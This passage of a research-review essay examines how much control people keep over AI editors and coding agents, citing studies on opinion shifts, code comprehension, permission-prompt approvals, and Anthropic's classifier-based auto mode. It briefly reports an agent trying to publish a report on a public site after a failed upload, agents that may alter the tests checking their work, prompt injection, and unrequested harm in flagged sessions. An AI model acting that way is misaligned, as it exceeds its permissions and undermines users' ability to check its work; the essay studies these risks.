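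There is some reason to expect a draft to protect the writer's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking participants for their opinions before the task because a stated opinion might be harder to change. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". But participants in the 2026 study had also recorded an opinion beforehand, and they still moved towards the AI's position. They had only answered a survey, though, and that was weeks earlier. A full draft contains the writer's reasons and doubts, and she can look at it while she considers an edit.

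An AI editor could also persuade people in ways that writing their own draft first does little to prevent. If the tool removes "probably" from the resident's letter and she accepts the change, she has stated a firmer view than she held, and self-perception theory predicts that she may become more certain. If the tool explains an edit, the explanation could give her another argument. To test these effects, researchers could have everyone write a draft, then randomly assign each person an editor that favors the bus lane, one that opposes it, or one that corrects only spelling. If a survey a few weeks later still found different opinions between the groups, writing first would not have been enough to prevent the editors from influencing people's views.

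## What happens when coding tools move from suggesting edits to doing whole tasks?

Control is easier to test in programming than in opinion writing. Researchers can run a program to see whether it works, then ask the person who submitted it what it does. They have also watched programmers move from tools that suggest a few lines to agents that carry out a whole task.

Suppose a programmer maintains the website for the bus lane consultation and wants to add a question about deliveries. With a code assistant, she opens the file with the form and starts typing. The assistant suggests the next few lines at the cursor, or she asks for a change in a chat panel and gets a diff to accept or reject. She decides which file to change next and runs the website to see whether the question appears.

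With an agent, she describes the question she wants. The agent finds the form and plans the change. It then edits the form, the database and the confirmation email, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again. She may see the code only after the agent finishes, as one diff covering several files.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. A model proposes an action, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. If the agent must ask permission before each action, the person still makes a decision at every step. Without those permission requests, the agent generates work autonomously. A product's name doesn't reliably show which kind of tool someone is using, because GitHub Copilot, which became popular for suggesting lines of code,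 now includes an agent.

### More finished tasks, less of the user's time

In spring 2025, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues compared the two kinds of tool (*Code with Me or for Me?*, 2025). They recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands, in random order, on two tasks of the same type. Some students gathered and analysed data from the web, while others added features to existing programs or fixed bugs in them.

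Participants completed 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent, equivalent to five and 12 people out of 20. The success rate more than doubled, rising by 35 percentage points, not the 35% the paper reports. Participants who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent, but these averages come from very few successes. The agent's total was 27.9 minutes including the time it worked alone, so it saved users effort but didn't finish sooner.

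Of the participants, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not test participants' understanding. But some participants' messages to the agent suggest that they had lost track of its work. One asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another had not expected it to create ten files of more than 1,000 lines each.

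Participants also always ran the code themselves when using Copilot, but they tended to ask the agent to run it and explain what it had changed, so they depended on the agent's account of its own work. Most said they would rather keep using Copilot, even though they had completed more tasks with the agent. Their inexperience may explain some of this reluctance, and people who use agents every day might check the work better or trust it more.

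Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, found that full automation could also make people less productive. They built two assistants for the spreadsheet program Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One tried to do the whole task. The other gave illustrated instructions for each step and offered to do the repetitive ones, such as sorting a column. Twenty people used both assistants.

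| Measure | Full automation | Guided automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet steps completed | 35.0% | 88.5% |
| Design steps completed | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Accuracy of completed spreadsheet work | 12.0% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy of completed design work | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Trial-and-error attempts | 192 | 89 |

Most participants felt more in control with the guided assistant, including 18 of the 20 on the spreadsheet tasks. One participant said full automation "felt like it had a mind of its own". In about three-quarters of the attempts with full automation, participants undid something it had done wrong.

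But the fully automatic assistant was a weak research prototype. It chose from a limited set of prepared functions and often failed when a request had several parts. Asked to colour only the quantities above 40, for example, it might colour the whole spreadsheet. These results show how people lose control when a tool makes mistakes, which is a different problem from losing track of a tool that works correctly. Even so, six of the 20 participants preferred full automation. One was a professional who wanted a design to work from and had no interest in learning to draw shapes in Figma.

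### Understanding code that an AI wrote

Chen and colleagues had only asked people how well they understood the code, whereas Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested participants' understanding in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe, with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the files or a chatbot that could not see the student's code. The chatbot offered only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

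Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. The researchers then surprised everyone with 12 questions about their own programs.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in your code | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Recognise your own code | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| Explain what a piece of code is for | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| Predict what a change to the code would do | 74.1% | 75.0% |

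The researchers tested recognition by showing students two snippets that did the same thing and asking which one was in their program. The agent users did little better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. Programmers can manage without remembering exact wording, but the agent users were also worse than the chatbot users at explaining what parts of their programs were for. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the effect of a change. The agent users may have had a fair idea of how the game behaved but a weaker grasp of how the code produced that behaviour.

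Everyone then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own game, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from a more complete program raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, but understanding it less well lowered them by about 20. These estimates are based on correlations, since the researchers could not randomly assign how well each student understood the code.

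The agent displayed its edits as diffs, so users could have learned about the code by reviewing them. The seven people who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt. These groups were small, and the first had also started with more knowledge of web programming. But even that group scored below the average chatbot user, which suggests that reviewing an agent's edits was a poor substitute for writing the code.

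This experiment doesn't show that going back to an ordinary code assistant would restore understanding, because people had to do much more of the writing themselves with the chatbot than they would with an assistant. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested Copilot itself with 15 graduate students, who added features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. With Copilot, they completed the first part in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2 without it. But their scores on questions about the application were not significantly different, at 48% with Copilot and 52% without it.

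Everyone had worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they began using Copilot, which should have raised their second score. A sample of 15 is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but the large improvement in performance clearly did not bring a similar improvement in understanding.

How students used Copilot may have mattered more than what kind of tool it was. It could suggest lines or write whole functions in its chat panel. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension. Students with higher comprehension scores looked back at their code an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the others. Checking may have helped them understand the code, or better programmers may check more.

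### Can authors spot changes to their own code?

One argument for human-first editing is that a person who wrote the original will notice when something in it is wrong. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) came close to testing this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one method (a short named piece of a program) without AI and another with the help of an AI chat. For a third method, they read only a description of what it should do.

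The researchers then planted errors in all three methods, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked participants to find them.

| Who wrote the code | Planted errors found | Average inspection time |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, without AI | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| The participant, with AI chat | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Someone or something else | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they produced with AI. This is good evidence that writing the code themselves helps people catch unwanted changes to it. But participants had written the code earlier in the same session and knew that it now contained errors. Someone reviewing an AI's edits to last month's work would have neither advantage. Even with both, participants missed more than one in ten of the errors in their own code.

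Participants still wrote methods much faster with AI, averaging 14 and a half minutes per method instead of nearly 25, though they spent an extra half-minute on inspection. They also missed 20% of the planted errors with AI, compared with 11.5% without it. Many programmers would reasonably accept that tradeoff for short, low-risk code.

The researchers made everyone in this experiment inspect the code, so the saving applies only when people do that. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI-assisted code only superficially when they first produced it, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

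### Approving an agent's actions

Some agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

In an experiment from the same report, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results fit research on automation bias and Bainbridge's warning about relying on people to watch for rare failures.

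Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a program called a classifier reviews each action and blocks those it judges risky. It blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so asking them to review everything the classifier allowed would have added almost no protection.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The experiment may also underestimate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used an environment where a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

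The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A user who sees only the agent's next command may not know where it came from.

People's habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

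The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let more than nine in ten turns finish. They may have stopped approving every action and started watching for signs of trouble. The figures don't measure whether they interrupted the right turns, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

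The August report suggests that people pay more attention when an agent asks them about something larger than a single action. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. A rejection may only be a request for a small improvement, so this doesn't mean 39% of plans were bad. A plan is about what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does, while a permission request may involve a command she has never seen.

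### How long would it take to read everything?

A programmer could skip the permission prompts and read all the code before using it. How practical this is depends on how much the agent writes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, a reasonable speed for ordinary prose, that output would take ten minutes to read. A typical session has about four prompts, so reading everything would take about 40 minutes, and probably longer because code is usually slower to read than prose.

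Over a week, the difference can be much larger. Ferris and Bonilla cite a programmer who went from committing a few hundred lines of code a week (adding them to the project's permanent record) to committing between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. The inspection times measured by Oertel and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what it would take to read all of that. If an average method has 25 lines and takes t minutes to inspect, then the time needed for L lines is

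hours = (L ÷ 25) × t ÷ 60

In the table, "a few hundred" means 300. Each method takes 2 minutes 33 seconds if the programmer produced the code with AI chat, and 4 minutes 8 seconds if she has never seen it. An agent's code probably falls between the two.

| Lines a week | Code she produced with AI chat | Code she has never seen |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 31 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | 28 hours |
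| 20,000 | 34 hours | 55 hours |

Reading all the code is a small task at 300 lines but a full-time job or more at 20,000. If she did as well as the participants in the experiment, she would still miss 20% to 33% of the errors. The estimate is probably too low for complicated software, where a mistake may involve several files, and too high for repetitive code that she can safely skim. It also assumes that her attention doesn't fade over the week.

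She could limit the agent's output to what she has time to read. Reading is much faster than writing by hand, so she would probably get more done than without AI. But she would have to give up most of the extra output, and an employer who sees a colleague committing 20,000 lines a week may not accept that.

### Control without reading every line

Defenders of autonomous work can reply that programmers have already given up reading every instruction their computers run. In the 1950s, the FORTRAN system began translating programs into machine instructions that people had previously written by hand. Ferris and Bonilla write that as checking every instruction became less practical, engineers turned to other kinds of assurance, such as standard tests and mathematical proofs that the translation was correct. They also acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because a translator like FORTRAN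 starts from an exact program, while an agent has to interpret a vague request and may change the tests meant to check its work.

People who use agents still make many of the important decisions. Anthropic's June analysis, which used a model to classify the decisions in each session, estimated that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If the programmer with the consultation website cares who sees the delivery question but not what the agent names a variable, she can keep the control that matters to her by specifying who sees the question and leaving the variable names to the agent.

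A good specification can prevent an agent from building the wrong thing, but it can't cover choices the programmer didn't know she was making. Suppose she asks for the question without mentioning storage. The form could work exactly as she asked even though the agent saved residents' addresses in a file anyone can download. Knowing what to specify takes expertise. That may be one reason 15% of sessions by people Anthropic's model rated as novices ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for people it rated intermediate or above.

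Tests can catch mistakes that a specification can't prevent, but only if someone thinks to test for them. In this example, a test that submits an answer and checks that it reaches the database would pass. Programmers may also leave the testing to the agent. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using a coding agent on an unfamiliar program. Those who most often asked the agent to check its work tended to spend the least time testing it themselves. One developer passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution. Ten people are too few to show a general pattern, but asking an agent to check its own work could easily make someone feel more in control than they are.

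Ferris and Bonilla's case study shows how far someone can get with specifications, tests and checkpoints. A woman with no formal training in software engineering used agents to build a system for a healthcare practice that handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. She could not have relied on reading the code. Instead, she approved each plan before an agent carried it out. Each change then had to pass tests and a review by a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation. Finally, she tried the change in a private copy of the system and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to real patient data.

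This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted, but less well for things she could learn about only from other software. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 of 100 checks fail to run and 76 of the other 80 pass, such a report shows a 95% pass rate, even though only 76 of the 100 checks passed.

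In the worst incident, a monitor that could make repairs misclassified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to fix it, which disrupted the system. The woman learned to check her tests by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the test failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. Her method only covers faults she has thought of. The reviewing agents might find others, but they used the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they could have missed the same faults. This single case can't show whether her system had fewer faults than one that professional programmers would have built.

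Interrupting an agent helps when someone is watching and the problem develops slowly enough to notice. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of the website, the programmer can stop it and restore the earlier version. Some actions happen too fast to interrupt. Anthropic describes an internal session in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. If it had gone through, the user could have deleted the page but not any copies other people had made. For such actions, the most reliable protection is to deny the agent access before it starts, as the woman in the case study did with her patients' data.

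## Which features of an editing tool keep more control with the person?

An editing tool can't work without access to the draft, so designers can't restrict it the way a programmer restricts an agent by denying it access to a database. But they can decide whether the tool overwrites the text or only suggests changes, how large each suggestion is, and how much work the writer has to do to use it. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly by asking writers how they felt.

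### One rewrite or five edits

Suppose the resident adds a third sentence to her letter about the bus lane:

"I think the bus lane on Mill Road is probably a good idea. But the shops lose there parking, and I would want to see a plan for deliveries before it opens. My neighbour runs the bakery and she gets flour at 6 every morning, so this isnt a small thing."

An AI could return the whole paragraph rewritten:

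"I think the bus lane on Mill Road is a good idea. But the shops lose their parking, and I look forward to seeing a plan for deliveries before it opens. The local bakery receives flour every morning, so this isn't a small thing."

It could also list the same changes as five separate edits, each of which asks her something different:

| Proposed edit | What she has to decide |
|---|---|
| "there" becomes "their" | Is the spelling wrong? |
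| "isnt" becomes "isn't" | Is an apostrophe missing? |
| Delete "probably" | Am I sure the lane is a good idea? |
| "would want to see" becomes "look forward to seeing" | Is the delivery plan a condition of my support? |
| "My neighbour runs the bakery and she gets flour at 6 every morning" becomes "The local bakery receives flour every morning" | Does it matter that I know her, or that the flour comes at 6? |

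She would probably want the first two edits and not the other three. The hour alone could matter to the council, since a bus lane that operates only from 7 would not affect the bakery's deliveries. If she can only accept or reject the whole paragraph, she can get the version she wants only by accepting it, finding the three unwanted changes and restoring her old wording from memory. If she can accept or reject each of the five edits separately, she can choose from 2⁵ = 32 versions, including the one she wants. She also contributes up to five bits of information instead of one, in terms of Arnold and Kim's amplification ratio. But if she clicks "accept all", she gets the same letter as if she had accepted the rewrite.

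Each edit also has to make sense on its own. Ordinary diff software would split the last edit into three, because both versions contain "bakery", "flour" and "every morning". If she accepted only the first piece, her letter would say "The local bakery and she gets flour at 6 every morning".

### Training a model to make separate edits

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to avoid this problem. The model edits abusive, flippant or hard-to-follow arguments from online discussions. For each edit, it lists the words to replace, the replacement and a reason.

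In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Here, each edit had to pass three tests:

- **Similarity:** The embeddings of the sentence before and after the edit must have a similarity above 0.6757.
- **Fluency:** The sentence must be at least as grammatical as before when this edit is the only one applied. The broken sentence about the bakery would fail.
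- **Conformity:** The pattern of kept, deleted, added and replaced words must resemble the patterns in a collection of about 173,000 human edits.

The model's reward for a set of edits combined two scores:

reward = α × appropriateness of the edited argument + (1 − α) × share of edits that pass

The software applied only the edits that had passed, then scored the argument's appropriateness. If no edits passed, the appropriateness part of the reward was zero. The other part was the share of edits that passed, and the number α set the balance between the two. For example, if four out of five edits pass, the share is 0.8. If the argument with those four edits scores 0.6 for appropriateness and α is 0.5, the reward is 0.7. A sweeping rewrite therefore gets a low reward if its separate changes fail the tests.

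The researchers tried the model on 225 arguments and used software to judge the results:

| System | Edits that passed all three tests | Arguments judged appropriate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rewriting system | 23.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| The same model, trained with the full reward | 66.9% | 42.2% |
| The same model, trained only for appropriateness | 31.6% | 89.8% |
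| GPT-5, with the same instructions | 61.8% | 61.8% |

After training, more of the model's edits could be used on their own, but it fixed fewer than half as many arguments as the version trained only for appropriateness. Three raters also saw little difference in how human-like the edits were, scoring them 4.46 out of 5, compared with 4.42 before training.

The researchers then ran the model on its own output for 11 rounds. The share of arguments judged appropriate rose by 24 percentage points, but their similarity to the originals fell by 0.24 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that the small edits gradually changed the arguments' meaning. Yet when people compared four versions of each argument for overall quality, they ranked the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time. These people had not written the arguments, so they had no reason to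 mind losing what the editing had removed.

The similarity test does little to prevent this drift, since an edit that deletes "probably" from the resident's letter would almost certainly pass. The training makes it easier for a writer to refuse one edit and keep the rest, but she still has to spot the edit she should refuse. No writers took part in the study, so it doesn't show how well writers would spot such edits.

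### Suggestions that leave the writing to the writer

Reza and colleagues interviewed 15 writers, who insisted that an AI should suggest changes and not overwrite their text. One novelist thought of suggestions as a "pop-up window" and expected to lose some ownership if the AI inserted words directly. Another writer said ownership came from the "moment of decision" about each suggestion. That writer also admitted to pressing Tab to let Gmail write "Yours sincerely", and saw the irony. The interviews show that writers value being able to refuse suggestions, but can't establish how carefully they decide whether to accept them.

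Some of the writers also wanted a switch to turn the AI off while they were concentrating, and narrower switches to stop it from correcting rule-breaking that was deliberate, such as the novelist's use of a comma to join two sentences. A narrow switch could protect a passage even when the writer isn't paying attention, because the tool would never propose the change. But it only works for changes that the writer can describe in advance and the software can recognise, so "leave my commas alone" is much easier to enforce than "don't make me sound more certain".

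In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) tested comments attached to particular passages. The writer asks about the whole document, for example where the verb tenses disagree, and the model returns comments, each with the exact words it refers to. The software then finds those words in the document, using the surrounding sentence or paragraph if they appear more than once. It discards the comment if the words don't appear.

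Twenty-two students revised essays with these comments and with an ordinary chat window. They had eight minutes per essay and worked on the wording of some and the structure of others.

| Average | Chat | Attached comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, when revising wording | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, when revising structure | 186 | 69 |
| Share of the essay changed, when revising wording | 22.5% | 6.8% |
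| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Agreement that they felt in control | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 51.8 | 80.7 |

One student described pasting in a whole revised essay from the chat after deciding "yeah that looks good to me". Another student, using the comments, had to ask, "Do I actually want this change in there?" The comments changed what people did as well as how they felt. Lou and colleagues consider the extra effort desirable because it came from thinking about the revisions. That is reasonable for a student learning to write, but someone with 30 emails to answer may prefer the chat window.

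Attaching the comments to passages may not have caused the difference. The comments averaged 29 words each, while the chat replies averaged 302 and could contain a complete revision ready to paste. Short pieces of advice in a chat window might have had much the same effect. The essays were also sample answers from a college admissions test, so the students weren't trying to preserve a meaning of their own. Changing less of an essay is better only if the rest didn't need changing. The experiment didn't test whether students caught bad advice.

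Arnold and Kim go further and propose a tool that never supplies a replacement passage. It highlights words where the writer might take the sentence in another direction, and shows a hint of one or two words when she points at one. In their example, a Wikipedia editor revising a book's description points at a highlighted "and", sees the hint "is", and realises that the sentence should say more about the book itself. She then writes "describes a process for groups to plan thinking", which uses neither word.

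If the resident used this tool, a highlight on "probably" might make her reconsider it, but the word would stay until she deleted it. She would not have to search for unwanted edits, because every change would be her own. This feature protects her control more than any other discussed here, but that judgment is based on how the tool works, because only its inventors and a few others have tried it, and only informally. They found it useful for tightening sentences but not for larger revisions. A highlight could still influence her opinion, as inline suggestions have done in experiments.

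A tool can also give people text that they have to rewrite before using. In *Ai.llude*, Zhou and Sterman (2024) asked 27 creative writers to spend about an hour on a short story. The writers could request a fluent continuation or a deliberately unfinished suggestion, which strung together four unrelated ideas: a turn in the plot, a detail of the setting, something happening in the background, and a humorous continuation. On average, they kept 60% of the words in the fluent suggestions and 16% of those in the unfinished ones, and made nearly twice as many edits to the unfinished ones.

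Part of the drop from 60% to 16% comes from the design, because a writer who chooses one of the four ideas and keeps it word for word has already discarded about three-quarters of the suggestion. The number of edits is better evidence that people did more rewriting, but it was almost uncorrelated with ownership (r = 0.1). Other measures of how much AI text people kept or rewrote correlated with ownership at only 0.2 to 0.3. Zhou and Sterman conclude that the relationship is still unclear. The share of words kept can also understate an AI's influence. One writer used none of the unfinished text but said it "did help me think about what I wanted".

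Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, compared ready-made sentences with questions about where a story might go. In each of 15 pairs, one person wrote while the other played the AI, choosing and adapting suggestions that a model had drafted. Writers tended to feel less in charge when the AI contributed more. This trade-off was weaker when suggestions inspired writers to develop their own ideas, which fits the earlier finding by Maier and colleagues that questions preserve more ownership than finished ideas do.

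### Seeing what the AI changed

If an AI edits a document directly, the writer needs a way to see what it did. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace built a tool with a chat window beside a text editor that both the person and the AI could use. They first tested it on 23 visitors to a Sydney museum, who wrote short science fiction stories. Those with the shared editor were more likely to say the story contained their own words than those with only a chat window, but the differences were not statistically significant.

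Another 25 people tried an improved version, in which the AI could change a single word without replacing the whole text. Most enjoyed using it, but it did not highlight the AI's edits. One person was "not quite sure which parts were mine", and another had to "slowly read through and identify the changes". A third asked for a button to undo the AI's contributions, apparently without noticing that the tool already had one.

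Ocampo and colleagues report that the people who asked for clearer marking also said they had done most of the work themselves. They may well have been right, but they still couldn't easily find an edit they didn't want. A survey about involvement would have missed this problem, which the researchers found only because they asked about the tool's limitations.

The grey suggestions in the editor built by Zhang and colleagues only partly solve this problem, because the colour disappears once the writer accepts them. If she rereads the text the next day, she can't use the colour to check where a claim came from. A record she could switch on when needed would help without cluttering the page.

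### A familiar voice and a longer prompt

Zhang and colleagues used the same editor to test two ways of making AI text feel more like the writer's own. Their 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. On a seven-point scale, participants' sense of ownership was about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, so the coach didn't prevent the loss. The small difference between the proposal and the cover letter may not be due to the coach, because people may feel more attached to a cover letter whatever tool they use.

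For half of the participants, the AI also adapted its suggestions to a sample of their earlier writing. This raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, even though they used more of the AI's text, by about 5 percentage points. A familiar style might make an unwanted sentence harder to spot, though the researchers didn't set out to test that. Some writers would dislike the feature. One professional told Reza and colleagues that they would "feel a little violated" if an AI trained itself on their style and tried to copy it.

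Joshi and Vogel tried to get people to contribute more by making short prompts inconvenient. Their tool has a gauge that fills as the person types and is full at 150 words. To submit a shorter prompt, the person has to fill the rest of the gauge by holding down a button for up to 60 seconds or moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times. A 15-word prompt requires holding the button for 54 seconds or moving the slider about 203 times.

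In the first experiment, 29 people used each method to have an AI write a short story. In the second, another 30 people did the same, but the AI also asked them questions while they wrote the prompt, such as how two characters had become friends.

| Median | Ordinary button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership, out of 100 | 28.3 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
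| Words in the prompt, with questions | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Ownership, with questions | 39.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |

Both methods led to longer prompts and a stronger sense of ownership. Adding questions made the prompts much longer still, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. In that experiment, ownership was only weakly related to prompt length (r = 0.28) and more closely related to how mentally demanding the task was (r = 0.5). One person felt a deeper connection to the story after using the slider because "I sort of had to work for it". Some of the extra ownership may have come from effort alone. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may also have contributed to the increases.

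Longer prompts can give people more control. The stories resembled the prompt more closely when it was longer, perhaps because the AI had less to invent. Röttger's models also distorted people's views less when given a full paragraph to start from. A detailed prompt is therefore worth the effort for someone who wants an AI to write the first draft, but the questions seem a better way to encourage detail than the slider.

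### What would a test of control look like?

None of these studies measured how many unwanted changes people catch when researchers plant them in their own writing. Researchers have tested the coach, the personalised style and the longer prompts mainly for their effect on feelings of ownership. They have shown that attached comments and unfinished suggestions also change how much AI text people use, but this is little evidence of whether the text still means what the writer intended. The best evidence on catching errors comes from the translation experiments, in which highlighting likely mistakes helped professionals fix more of the planted ones.

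A similar experiment could compare a whole rewrite with separate edits. Each participant would write a short opinion piece, and the AI would make ten harmless corrections and two harmful changes to the meaning. Half of the writers would see the result as a new paragraph and half as a list of 12 edits. The researchers would count how many harmful changes each group removed and how many harmless corrections it rejected. This simple experiment would test the main claim that companies make for tracked changes.

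Separate edits would probably work better on a text that short, because each one shows the writer where to look, but they may work less well on a long text. The students who used attached comments had about 14 to review in seven and a half minutes, about half a minute each. At that pace, reviewing 200 edits to a long report would take about an hour and 40 minutes. Few people would keep that up, and the coding testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after approving many safe ones.

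A tool could save the writer's attention by letting her approve all the spelling corrections at once and review the other edits one at a time. The model trained by Ziegenbein and colleagues already gives a reason for each edit, which software could use to sort them. But the model could give the wrong reason, and Claude Haiku reversed a student's comparison when it was only supposed to correct the grammar. It would be safer to group only the edits that simple software can check, such as adding the apostrophe to "isnt", and let the writer decide on edits to words like "probably".
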